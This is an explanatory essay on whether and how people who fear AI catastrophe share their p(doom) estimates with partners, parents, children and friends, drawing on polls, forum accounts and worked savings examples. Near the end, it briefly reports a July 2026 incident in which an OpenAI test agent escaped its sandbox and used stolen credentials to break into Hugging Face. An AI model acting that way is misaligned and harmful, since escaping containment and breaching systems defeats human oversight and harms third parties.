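# Whether and how to discuss AI doom estimates with family and partners

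## What a doom estimate says, and why sharing one is difficult

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparably bad and permanent outcome. In probability notation, P(x) means the probability of x. The term probably first appeared in an online comment in 2009. AI researchers adopted it as shorthand, partly as a dark joke, and newspapers started using it in 2023, when several famous computer scientists began to warn about the technology. The underlying worry is that companies will build superintelligence before anyone has solved alignment. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at almost everything, and alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers and users intend.

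People who take this worry seriously have to decide what to say to their partners, parents, children and friends. Telling someone one's own estimate (disclosure) is a smaller step than persuading them to share it, though the two are easily mixed in conversations at home. Many first-hand accounts of such conversations are on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk. Others are on the EA Forum, the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources.

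### Which outcome, by when, and on what condition

"My p(doom) is 20%" can mean different things because people define doom differently. Some count only extinction, while others also count permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future. The choice of definition can more than double the estimate. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later worked at the US AI Safety Institute, wrote in 2023 that he put about 20% on most people dying within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and about 50% on humanity having irreversibly damaged its future in that time.

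Looser terms, such as "AI disaster," cause more confusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports estimates from a standing panel of AI experts. The median expert put the chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage at 62%. The median estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2050 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years was between 1% and 5%, depending on how fast AI advances. If a son tells his mother that "experts expect an AI disaster," she can't tell which of these he means.

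An estimate's time frame matters as much. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the AI company Anthropic, said there was a more than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). The same 10% spread over a century would be much less alarming to the parent of a small child.

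Then there is the condition. Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, gave 50% in October 2026, but only on the assumption that someone creates superintelligence. An estimate of this kind has to be multiplied by the chance that the assumption comes true. As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose a woman thinks there is a 30% chance of doom if companies build superintelligence, and a 60% chance that they build it by 2040:

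0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18, or 18% by 2040.

The calculation assumes that only superintelligence would cause doom and that any doom would come quickly. She may quote 30% at dinner one week and 18% the next without having changed her mind or misled anyone. Her brother, who hears both, could reasonably conclude that she is making the numbers up.

People disagree about the second factor. Their estimates of when AI will reach a given level, called timelines, differ by decades. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence would arrive before 2100, meaning roughly AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work for a comparable cost. If it does arrive, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it comes before 2039 and a 50% chance that it comes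 before 2050. Someone who kept the 30% from the illustration but used those dates would get about 6% by 2039 (0.80 × 0.25 × 0.30), a third of the woman's figure. The experts answered in April and May 2026, and their dates may already be too late. That September, a large team of OpenAI's AI agents solved Navier–Stokes, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, as Klainerman (2026) recounts in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*

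Two further ambiguities get less attention. An estimate may reflect only the speaker's own reasoning, or it may also allow for the views of people who disagree. In 2024, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton put the risk above 50% on his own reasoning, but at 10–20% after allowing for other people's views. The form of the question can also greatly change the answers of people who are not used to thinking about small probabilities. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that members of the public gave extinction estimates a million times lower when researchers asked for odds instead of percentages, so an uncle who says "maybe 5%" may only mean "unlikely".

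### Current estimates

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%, and that description covers more than extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, quotes him along with two others whose statements contain no number. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and Elon Musk of xAI has called AI a fundamental risk to civilization.

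For forecasts with a fixed outcome and date, the best recent source is the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which answered in May and June 2026. These are the median expert's probabilities that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the people alive, within a five-year period:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
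| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A relative who asks "what do the experts think?" could hear 2% or 10% for the same century from the same people, depending on which row is quoted. After this autumn's results in mathematics, the slow row is hard to treat as the default. Neither row is quite a p(doom), because the threshold is killing a tenth of humanity, a much lower bar than extinction, and a future in which everyone survives but is powerless would not count.

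Some informed people reject doom estimates altogether. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, put the risk below 0.01% in 2024. Klainerman, a mathematician, calls predictions that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible. He grants that AI systems can now improve parts of their own machinery, but argues that they do so under human direction and toward goals that humans supply, far short of the self-sustaining acceleration that the extinction scenario needs. Irving's 50% is more than 5,000 times LeCun's figure. Irving's condition explains some of that gap, but most of it must be real disagreement.

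Older figures still circulate, and a relative who searches will find them. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high answers; the middle 90% of responses ran from 0% to 70%. The 2023 figures have lasted partly because newer results were slow to appear. In October 2025, AI Impacts still listed the 2024 results as coming soon in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods. Estimates were lower in a 2022 forecasting tournament, where the median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, as Hadshar reported with the Forecasting Research Institute. All of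 these figures predate several generations of AI models, so they should be presented as past estimates rather than current ones.

A relative may also ask a chatbot. Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models and found that their answers converged on about 10%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what humans have written, shaped by training, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. The narrow range probably isn't a sign of consensus, since human estimates are much further apart.

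### What relatives may already have heard

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, publicly accused both companies of risking human extinction in a race to self-improving superintelligence. According to Klainerman, his thread on X drew more than 170 million views within days. Researchers at Anthropic backed him. On 9 September the news site Axios published *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), an explainer for readers who had started asking about p(doom).

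Polls from the following weeks found widespread worry. In a *Politico* survey of 2,064 US adults from 13–15 September, 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans also worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

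In the 2023 survey of researchers, no more than about one in twenty answered above 70%, so the 17% of the public mentioned above are more pessimistic than nearly everyone in the field. A listener from that group would probably find a p(doom) of 15% reassuring.

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered US voters from May and June, before Coxon's warning. In it, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. These percentages can't be combined to show a rising trend, because "likely", "moderate risk" and "somewhat concerned" are different questions. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* does compare two dates. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among American liberals but went from 45% to 44% among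 conservatives. In some families, the subject will now sound partisan.

A relative who says "I worry about that too" may also have a different risk in mind. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% said the bigger concern was humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% said it was AI agents acting on their own, which is closer to what most people on LessWrong mean by doom. Many listeners will also wonder about the motives behind the warnings. In the *Politico* survey, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

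By late 2026, a partner or relative has often already heard about AI doom. CNN has reported on worried parents, George Rosenfeld has published a family letter on the subject, and the conversation may well start with the other person asking "is this true?" or "is this what you've been worrying about?" Answering a direct question is easier than raising the subject, but harder to put off, and the other person can draw conclusions even from a vague answer by someone who follows the field closely.

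### Distress, silence and error

Anyone who shares a doom estimate has to consider how it may affect the listener. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, a LessWrong post by a new parent who expects catastrophe, compares the feeling to having a terminally ill loved one with an uncertain but small number of years left, except that the diagnosis covers everyone. The writer has developed ways of living with this belief, partly borrowed from psychotherapy. A partner or parent who takes on the same belief in one evening doesn't have these, and usually has less power to act on it.

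Saying nothing can also do harm. A couple can't really decide together whether to have a child, or how much to save for old age, if one of them privately doubts that they will reach old age. Keeping the belief to oneself can also be lonely, even when no decision depends on it. The same author holds that truth is better than any comforting falsehood, but he is writing about what he lets himself believe, and it doesn't follow that other people must hear it. His wife's letter to their infant daughter falls somewhere between sharing the belief and keeping it private, because she wrote "I don't know that we can offer you a good world" to a child who cannot read yet.

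The speaker's estimate may also be too high or too low. Researchers' answers range from near zero to 70% and beyond, so many sincere and well-informed people must be badly wrong. Track records don't show which ones. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 short-term questions from its 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts had done about equally well, although their extinction estimates had differed roughly eightfold. The LessWrong author puts the chance of things going well at perhaps 3% or 5% and adds that he isn't sure. He also admits that he is tempted to raise his p(doom) because certainty is easier to bear than doubt, and he suspects that depression darkens every prediction a person makes. A frightened listener will rarely think to ask whether either has affected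 the estimate.

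## The arguments for telling and for keeping quiet

A husband who thinks AI may well kill everyone can lie to his wife about it (for instance, by saying he isn't worried), stay silent, answer truthfully if she asks, or volunteer his estimate. People arguing about whether to tell relatives often don't distinguish between these options, and then offer a good reason for not volunteering an estimate as if it also justified a lie.

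### Lying, silence and honest answers

*AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (Mowshowitz, 2023) distinguishes lying about AI risk from not bringing it up. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks that if people build human-level AI reasonably soon, it will very likely wipe out everything of value. A reader asked him whether it was cruel to explain this to "the normies in our lives", and compared it to telling a dying grandmother that there probably isn't a heaven. Mowshowitz said he wouldn't lie to the grandmother if she asked, but he would think it cruel to raise the subject if she wasn't asking and her belief wasn't harming her decisions or her experience. In general he leans towards openness, but he leaves people alone where changing their minds wouldn't help, and he considers whether the particular person would want to know.

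The condition about decisions matters a great deal for a 35-year-old partner but little for the grandmother, who has few decisions left to make. Permission to stay silent with her therefore doesn't extend to him.

Asking whether someone would want to know is sensible but awkward, because "Would you want to know if I thought something terrible was coming?" reveals most of the answer. Asking became easier once the debate reached the general public, a shift Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). A daughter can now ask her father what he thought of the news and see whether he wants to keep talking about it.

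Few people defend outright lying, though one LessWrong commenter suggested that learning to lie well might be compassionate if the truth wouldn't benefit the listeners. The commenter was discussing people who had lost a belief that others around them still held. A more common temptation is to mention a smaller worry instead of the real one, for example by saying "I'm just a bit concerned about jobs". *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, rejects that tactic in public debate, partly because it is dishonest and partly because people are good at noticing when someone argues from a concern that isn't their main one. The tactic would probably work even worse at home, because a spouse has had far more practice at noticing this than a voter has.

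A truthful answer can also mislead. Axios pointed out that people inside an AI lab may use a p(doom) of 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, but almost nobody would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. The term also has a dozen or so possible meanings, according to *Stop talking about p(doom)*, so a bare number may leave a relative more frightened than the speaker is.

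### Whether the listener is better off knowing

In *You will be OK*, Boaz Barak, a professor who works on alignment at an AI company, tried to comfort young LessWrong readers whose gloom had worried him. He argued that if some probability X of doom is beyond a person's control, that person should concentrate on the remaining 1 − X, much as a generation of Americans and Russians got on with their lives under the threat of nuclear war. Several commenters objected that nobody could honestly promise readers they would be OK. In an addendum of 1 January 2026, Barak agreed that he could guarantee nothing. He meant that the most likely outcome was a vast improvement in most people's lives, and that people should live day to day as though they would be fine.

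A parent with a p(doom) of 30% can truthfully tell a frightened teenager, "I think we'll probably be fine, and I plan as if we will," but saying "you'll be fine" would overstate their confidence. A parent with a p(doom) of 70% would be lying even to say "I think we'll probably be fine."

A commenter who used to work with hospice patients replied to Barak that the least worried patients were typically those who had most fully accepted what was coming. Telling people that the experts have things in hand seemed disingenuous to this commenter, and likely to encourage denial. Doctors tell patients the good and the bad about every option before treatment, and people worried about AI also have choices to make, such as whether to put family ahead of career for a few years.

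The comparison has a serious weakness. A terminal diagnosis usually rests on scans, tests and the records of many earlier patients, but there are no records of earlier civilizations that built superintelligence, which is partly why informed estimates of the risk differ so much. The EA Forum post *Maybe AI risk shouldn't affect your life plan all that much* argues that nobody knows the odds and that people should discount speculation about future technology very heavily. Hospice patients also have to accept a death that is close and nearly certain, while someone with a p(doom) of 20% has to live with uncertainty about a catastrophe they think probably won't happen. And the calm patients may have found acceptance easier because they were calmer people to begin with.

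Barak rejected the analogy too. He preferred the comparison with nuclear war, though he thought it imperfect because people will feel AI's effects, good and bad, whether or not there is a catastrophe. Another commenter objected that even nuclear war isn't all or nothing, since simple precautions would greatly improve a person's chances of surviving.

These objections weaken the part about treatment less than the part about acceptance. Doctors discuss uncertain prognoses too, and patients choosing a treatment need to hear about the uncertainty as much as the risk. That is a reason to tell a partner about an estimate before a decision that depends on it, but a much weaker reason to volunteer one to a grandmother.

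arisAlexis (2025), in *To know or not to know*, comes closest to the opposite view, though mostly in a comment underneath the post. The post itself leans towards telling people that AI is about to transform the world, even if they can't influence the outcome. They could take the life-changing trip now, or look after their health in case AI soon cures ageing, or buy shares in the companies that stand to gain. They would also be less likely to freeze when events move fast, as some inhabitants of Pompeii are said to have done. On the other side, arisAlexis lists anxiety in people prone to it and political upheaval that could bring dangerous leaders to power.

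When a commenter said the post had left out extinction, arisAlexis replied that knowing one might die, with no way to change course, adds no value unless the aim is a worldwide revolt against the AI labs. This is hard to reconcile with the post, because if a chance of upheaval is a reason to take the trip now, a chance of death is at least as good a reason. Mowshowitz objects more convincingly that living as if there were no tomorrow is fun for a week or a month, perhaps a year, and then feels empty. If he is right, a relative would gain less from the knowledge than arisAlexis' post suggests.

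People who keep quiet about a risk usually do so to avoid frightening others. The LessWrong post *Why are people so scared of causing fear* questions this reason with a story from early 2020. The writer was discussing the coming pandemic with a friend in an Uber, and the friend wanted to talk more quietly so as not to scare the driver, even though the friend believed that a deadly virus was spreading and that the driver was in danger. The writer asks what right anyone has to withhold information about a real risk from people who would act on it, just to protect their feelings.

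That argument depends largely on the listener being someone "who would act on it." The driver could have bought a mask or stayed at home. A retired aunt can do very little to protect herself from superintelligence, so the case for alarming her is weaker, even if the danger is greater.

Even a low estimate can provoke a strong reaction. *Feelings about the end of the world*, an EA Forum post, describes how hard it hit the writer when a friend's spouse received a diagnosis with a 1% chance of death. The writer, who has a young son, puts humanity's danger from AI above 1% and fears breaking down after looking at it for too long. The post compares dwelling on the danger to staring at the sun, and recommends using instruments to learn how bright it is instead. Someone who limits their own exposure this way has good reason to let a listener do the same.

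Jem Bendell, a professor who believes that environmental damage and other pressures have already brought on an era of societal collapse, faced the same choice about what to tell his family. Around 2019 he drafted a letter to his parents, then in their mid-seventies, which he reproduces in *Talking with relatives about societal collapse*. He predicted shortages, very high prices, authoritarian politics and war. He suggested that they think about communal living and growing food, and wondered whether people should look for painkillers such as morphine in case of a painful death. His father had told him to give people some hope, and Bendell replied in the letter that he had found he didn't need hope.

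Bendell never sent it and set up a family WhatsApp group instead. As he recalls, he didn't want to recommend responses his parents couldn't easily adopt, because they might just feel bad and then push the matter out of mind. He also turned down television appearances that year, because people watching alone would learn that they were vulnerable and have nobody to talk to about it. The subject came up later, and he and his father grew closer in his father's last years, though Bendell never asked whether those talks had helped. He now recommends explaining one's own conclusions without trying to convince anyone quickly.

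Bendell's reason is stronger for extinction, since preparations such as growing vegetables won't help. But it concerns both what listeners can do with the news and who will be there to support them afterwards. A son who visits his parents every Sunday can support them more than a letter or a television interview could, and he can stop if they have heard enough.

### Whether telling helps anyone else

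In a LessWrong thread for basic questions about AI risk, one person asked how to make acquaintances care as much as possible. They asked whether they should play down their fears to avoid sounding crazy or bring up the subject at every meeting, and whether it would be best to claim to be "mildly concerned", which would be a lie.

One commenter asked why ordinary people needed to care, arguing that telling everybody about AIDS or groundwater pollution does some good because those problems call for care from everybody. Dangerous AI, in this commenter's view, is more like nuclear war or risky virus research, where a few people work on the problem nearly full time. The commenter didn't object to recruiting more of them, but saw no use in telling a mother-in-law about AI doom.

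The questioner disagreed, arguing that creating a superintelligence is a grab for power and that people should have a say in what happens to them, or at least some idea of what is coming. An artist can describe a good future as well as a machine-learning researcher can. Politicians care more when voters do, and other countries may trust a nation's AI projects more if its public insists on safety. The questioner also gave a personal reason, that it is depressing when nobody else knows what you are talking about.

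Events have strengthened the political reply by suggesting that ordinary people can put pressure on politicians over AI. After Coxon's warning, Axios reported that Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, was convening a briefing for senators on AI's dangers. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that widespread anger about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance connects with the movement's fears about losing control of AI. It cites an NBC News poll in which voters had a worse net opinion of AI than of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency.

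Still, the effect of a viral warning is little guide to the effect of telling one mother-in-law, who has one vote and may already be worried. If the aim is to recruit her, the conversation is persuasion rather than disclosure, and she may resent discovering that partway through. Her right to a say in the future is a better reason to tell her, because it holds even if she does nothing. But that right equally entitles her to hear from people who think the danger is small.

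Being alone with the belief is the only reason on the questioner's list that is specific to personal relationships. *Feelings about the end of the world* describes keeping quiet partly to avoid upsetting others, and not thinking of this as harmful until someone pointed out how much harder it is to come to terms with the belief alone. Rosenfeld wrote to his family because he could no longer sit through normal conversations with them without mentioning it. However, little research supports the worry about isolation. *Knowing too much alone*, an EA Forum post, suggests that isolation may hurt people who work on AI safety, but says that its author knows of no study and is reasoning by analogy.

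If isolation does hurt, a worried person needs somebody to talk to, and a colleague or friend who already follows the subject may be enough. A partner is different, because a partner who notices months of low mood will look for an explanation and may conclude that the marriage is the problem.

### Children

Mowshowitz wouldn't hide the risk from his children, just as he wouldn't hide the risk of nuclear war, but he wouldn't press it on them. He thinks telling children they may not get to grow up is unhelpful, and that sitting them down for a serious talk, as parents do about drugs, would distress them for no benefit.

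A commenter wasn't satisfied and asked how and when he would present the information. The commenter knew of no concrete policy for this and thought it important for anyone considering having children.

Someone without children answered that every child learns about death, and any child might die before growing up. To a child, extinction may not seem very different from nuclear war or ordinary war, which many children have had to face. A parent wrote that they hadn't had the conversation yet because their children hadn't asked. This parent thought young children mostly fear their own death and separation from the people they love. In the parent's view, the death of everyone else adds less, and the thought of everyone dying together might even be a comfort. Learning about death in general had led to some tears at bedtime, but losing someone they knew affected the children more.

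Another exchange shows how a truthful answer can miss a child's concern. An eight-year-old asked their father whether humans would go extinct in the child's lifetime. He said definitely not, because if you're alive, humans aren't extinct yet. The child replied that this didn't make them feel better. The father had answered a question about logic when the child wanted to know about danger.

None of the replies gives an age. In effect they advise parents to wait until a child asks and then answer, and Julia Wise, who writes in *Raising children on the eve of AI* that she says "not a lot" to her own children about AI, seems to do much the same. Waiting works less well with children who don't ask because they have already heard about it at school or on a phone, and with older children. A 17-year-old's choice between a long degree and a job may depend on what a parent believes about the next decade,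 and Mowshowitz would be readier to speak up with an adult facing that kind of decision.

### When silence affects a shared decision

A simple calculation can show when an estimate starts to matter to someone else. This is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a couple can put an amount C into savings, and that it will be worth 2C to them in old age if the world survives and nothing if it doesn't. With p for the probability of doom before they need the money, saving pays when

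(1 − p) × 2C > C, that is, when p is below 50%.

Suppose the couple put in C = $10,000, and the savings will be worth $20,000 if there is no catastrophe. If the husband's estimate of doom is 20%, the savings are worth 0.80 × $20,000 = $16,000 to him, so he should want to keep saving. His wife's plan stands whether or not he tells her. If his estimate is 60%, the savings are worth 0.40 × $20,000 = $8,000 to him, which is less than the couple put in, so by his own estimate they should stop saving.

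His silence now affects her, so she has a claim to know. He may quietly pay less into retirement savings, which changes her old age for a reason she can't examine. Or he may keep paying while thinking it a waste, and she will wrongly believe they agree.

The 50% threshold depends on the made-up return, so it will differ for other decisions. If saving returns R times its cost, it is worthwhile when p is below 1 − 1/R. A plan that returns 1.25 times its cost stops being worthwhile at 20%, while one that returns four times its cost is still worthwhile at 70%. So even a modest p(doom) can matter to a couple considering a plan that was barely worthwhile anyway.

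Mowshowitz would keep saving at much higher estimates than the example allows. He argues that money could be very useful in some strange futures, and that being unready for a normal future is stressful and unfair to the people who love you. He adds that Americans can usually empty a retirement account early for a 10% penalty plus tax. In the example, if the couple always saw doom coming in time to withdraw and enjoy 90% of their money, and paid no tax on it, saving would be worthwhile up to a p(doom) of about 91%. That threshold is too high, since there may be no warning, but it shows that a person with an estimate of 60% shouldn't be sure that saving is pointless.

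*How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, an EA Forum post, proposes that people estimate the chance that transformative AI will *not* arrive before they retire, and save that percentage of what they would normally save. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The post reasons that after it arrives, people may be dead or so rich that savings hardly matter. A wife with a p(doom) of 20% might put the chance of transformative AI before she retires at 60%. Under this rule she would cut her savings from $1,000 a month to $400, so her husband would have a claim to hear about her timelines even though her p(doom) is well below 50%.

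The post's author admits that the right amount is probably somewhat higher, and that anyone who expects to lose their job to AI soon has more reason to save. A commenter would invest the savings in AI companies. Two people who agree about the technology could therefore still disagree about the pension, which is another reason to decide together.

Telling may also leave the plan unchanged. If the husband's estimate is 60%, his wife's is 10%, and they give the two equal weight, the average is 35%, and in the original example they keep saving. Telling her still gives her a chance to correct him, which is valuable when nobody has much evidence for their estimate.

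People have acted on such beliefs before. Mowshowitz recalls that employees of the RAND Corporation, who planned US nuclear strategy, didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to need them. One EA Forum commenter reported opting out of workplace pensions. Another had put plans for a second child on hold indefinitely after coming to expect powerful AI much sooner, although both spouses wanted the child. A couple who restart a pension after a few years can recover some of the loss, but they may not be able to make up a delay in having a child. A partner who doesn't know the reason for waiting may therefore find out only when it is too late to object.

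## How such conversations have gone

Telling a partner doesn't mean that the two of them will then decide things together, because the partner may just disagree.

### Partners

A longtime LessWrong user, writing from a throwaway account, described a partner with an advanced technical degree who wasn't worried about AI. The user had grown more and more alarmed while reading Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer who argues that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and sent her some of his posts, hoping she would take the danger more seriously. She answered that the risks weren't a big deal and that they shouldn't worry. She thought that good AIs would fight the bad ones, and that anyone intelligent enough to cause trouble would understand that people gain by cooperating.

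The poster found this shallow, and both arguments do have well-known weaknesses. Good AIs can only fight bad ones if someone has built good ones, which is the unsolved part of alignment. A superintelligence with little to gain from people could understand cooperation and still not cooperate. The poster could have asked her about either point, but instead asked LessWrong whether to leave her, saying they loved her but might not be able to live with someone who didn't share their concern for humanity's long-term future.

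Three people answered. One asked why agreement mattered so much, and whether the poster was planning a big life change that she would refuse to go along with. If it would be enough for her to understand the worry without sharing it, this person suggested telling her about the poster's feelings and doubts as well as the reasoning. Another guessed that the couple had already argued and that hurt feelings had distorted both people's reasoning. This person added that someone can believe in the risk and reasonably decide not to think about it, since worrying would make them unhappier and change almost nothing.

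The bluntest answer came from someone who also admitted to some fear of AI. This person wrote that the poster had confused a shared fear with a shared value, since nothing in the story suggested that the partner didn't care about humanity's future. She had read a few articles and wasn't convinced, while the poster had had much longer to become convinced. The respondent warned against making a relationship depend on a group's beliefs and recommended looking up the BITE model, a checklist for spotting cult-like control.

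This seems right about the partner, who replied with a hopeful forecast rather than indifference. But different beliefs can matter even when a couple has the same values, for instance if one of them wants to stop saving for old age. So the question about planned changes is more useful for most couples.

One commenter, joking in the voice of a language model, compared the couple to an interfaith marriage and added that the post might be a parody of a rationalist seeking rational relationship advice. If so, the girlfriend and her arguments are invented, though the advice is real. Readers of the thread can't tell whether the post is a parody or whether the couple stayed together. Another commenter gave a less dramatic example from their own life. Their boyfriend was continuing with college and wanted to help with the problem without trying to solve all of it himself.

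A strong reaction can also end discussion of the subject. A commenter on Wise's post about raising children wrote that they and their girlfriend would like to have kids, but that they generally try not to bring up AI around her. She had become very anxious while listening to a podcast about AI from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation linked to effective altruism, and it seemed to be bad for her. The commenter doesn't expect their own work to affect how AI turns out, and reasoned that even if catastrophe is likely, there is nothing they can do about it.

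That is a good reason to spare her a running commentary on AI news, but not to say nothing when they discuss children, because having a child is her decision as much as the commenter's. It is also unclear whether she asked for the silence, for example by saying "please only talk to me about this when we have something to decide", or whether her partner chose it for her.

In both couples, the woman heard much about AI doom from someone other than her partner. Yudkowsky writes for readers he has never met, and a podcast host can't see when a listener has had enough. Neither story shows how the woman would have reacted to a few sentences from her partner.

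Another commenter on Wise's post, whose family was considering another child, had been "secretly thinking many of the same things", but didn't say whether they had kept these thoughts from their partner. They favoured having children anyway, arguing that humanity can't prosper alongside AI if there are no people.

### Friends

Friends seldom have to plan a pension or a family together, so disagreement matters less between them, but the conversation can still go badly. A writer who gives public talks on AI risk described on LessWrong how it goes when friends who don't share his view ask what he has been up to. He won't whitewash the outlook or pretend that his own efforts have achieved much, so his answer is gloomy. The gloomier it gets, the kinder the friend becomes, which annoys him because he feels that the friend is treating his state of mind as the problem rather than AI.

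When he moves to a lighter topic, the conversation goes smoothly, but he thinks AI risk is too important to drop. When he goes into detail about what governments and others could do, friends ask about China, Donald Trump and market forces. He considers these fair questions, but so difficult that a moderately clever friend who is only playing devil's advocate will probably win the argument, and may then wonder why someone without a workable plan keeps going on about it. He has also told friends that they are talking about his mood while he is talking about a threat to everyone, including them, and that they have as much reason as he does to work on it. At least one of those conversations became unpleasant.

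He admits that he doesn't know how to handle these talks, because he wants them to stay pleasant but also doesn't want to miss a chance to convince anyone. Trying to convince people probably causes most of the trouble. A friend who asks about someone's work has agreed to hear about it, but then finds that the answer is also an attempt to persuade them. The friend's kindness also makes sense, because someone who thinks a danger is imaginary can help only with the fear.

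A commenter who had met the same frustration thought that arguing for AI risk looks a lot like evangelism. The speaker is concerned for every soul on earth, warns of imminent danger from powerful forces that nobody can yet observe, and needs the listener to convert. A kind listener sympathises without taking the worldview seriously, but loses patience if the speaker keeps at it. The writer replied that he used to talk more about humanity's grand future, but now mainly worries about whether he, his loved ones and the other eight billion people alive will make it into the 2030s and 2040s. That sounds less like evangelism, but a listener who doubts the danger will still hear it as prophecy.

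Another commenter objected to telling friends that everyone is in the same boat, because the friends dispute whether the danger is real and saying this dismisses their view. The commenter thought it would be better to treat the danger as a premise and discuss what would follow from it. The writer answered that his conversations had usually reached that stage already, and that it was the worst part, because a friend who assumes the danger is real only for the sake of argument almost always sounds condescending to him.

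He then reversed the positions and imagined that a deeply religious friend, afraid that a sibling would burn in hell for being in a same-sex relationship, asked him for advice that assumed hell exists. He thought he would find it very hard not to sound condescending, and he doesn't much blame his friends for sounding that way. This is only his guess at how the listener feels, but few people in these threads attempt one.

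Someone else in the discussion suspected that people who see practically no risk have emotional reasons for not believing in it. A commenter offered a counterexample, an open-minded philosophy professor with whom they had discussed AI. The professor raised one doubt after another. Each needed a long discussion, and they never resolved some of them, such as whether moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks. (If they do, a superintelligence might discover them and behave well.) The professor came away taking the risk somewhat seriously, but he wasn't especially concerned, because students and colleagues are always trying to convince him of strange things.

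The commenter realised afterwards that the debate about morality had been unnecessary, because an AI might be mistaken about morality or indifferent to it, and that they had prolonged the debate because they were eager to argue. The person who had suspected emotional motives shifted slightly towards thinking that more people are just bad at reasoning. That explanation isn't much kinder to the professor, whose caution was reasonable for someone who hears many clever arguments and can't check them all.

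In one case, feelings worked better than arguments. The EA Forum writer who compared dwelling on the danger to staring at the sun also collected friends' reactions. One friend had known about AI risk for some time and had talked about it before, but it sank in only when the friend spoke to someone in a similar family situation and saw how strongly that person reacted. This might be hard to accept for the writer on AI risk who had a panel's title changed from "fears" to "risks" because he wanted to stick to facts and evidence. The case also shows that one parent's dread can easily pass to another.

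The same EA Forum writer was struggling with the thought that her young son might not grow up when a friend told her that AI will extend the boy's life in expectation, meaning on average over all the ways things could go. With invented numbers, suppose he would live another 75 years in a world without advanced AI. With it, he has a 20% chance of dying in 10 years and an 80% chance of living another 150, thanks to better medicine:

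0.20 × 10 + 0.80 × 150 = 122 years.

The average rises even with the 20% included. It wouldn't rise if medicine improved only modestly, since using 90 years instead of 150 gives an average of 74. The comfort therefore depends on a large and uncertain benefit, but she found the calculation surprisingly reassuring. Her friend hadn't told her that the danger was unreal or that she should think about it less, which is what the writer on AI risk hears in his own friends' sympathy.

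### When the listener needs an explanation first

The EA Forum author who suspected that isolation harms people in AI safety works as a coach for people in that field. Several clients had told the coach that they couldn't talk to anyone outside it about how the work feels. According to the coach, the obstacle was that their friends didn't know enough to understand what was making them anxious, not that they disagreed. Either the conversation became a 20-minute explanation of alignment, timelines and the ways AI might cause disaster, or the friend immediately reassured them that somebody surely had it under control.

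Therapy can run into the same difficulty. A client may spend most of a session explaining why more computing power matters or how an AI agent differs from a chatbot, which leaves little time for the anxiety. The coach gives an example from July 2026, when an OpenAI test agent escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People who already worried about containment felt that a hypothetical problem had become real. Outside the field, the incident got a short burst of coverage, and hardly anyone brought it up at dinner.

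Some of the coach's clients may also expect ridicule. JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" wouldn't win the future, and critics often dismiss detailed disaster scenarios as catastrophizing. The coach grants that some of the criticism is fair.

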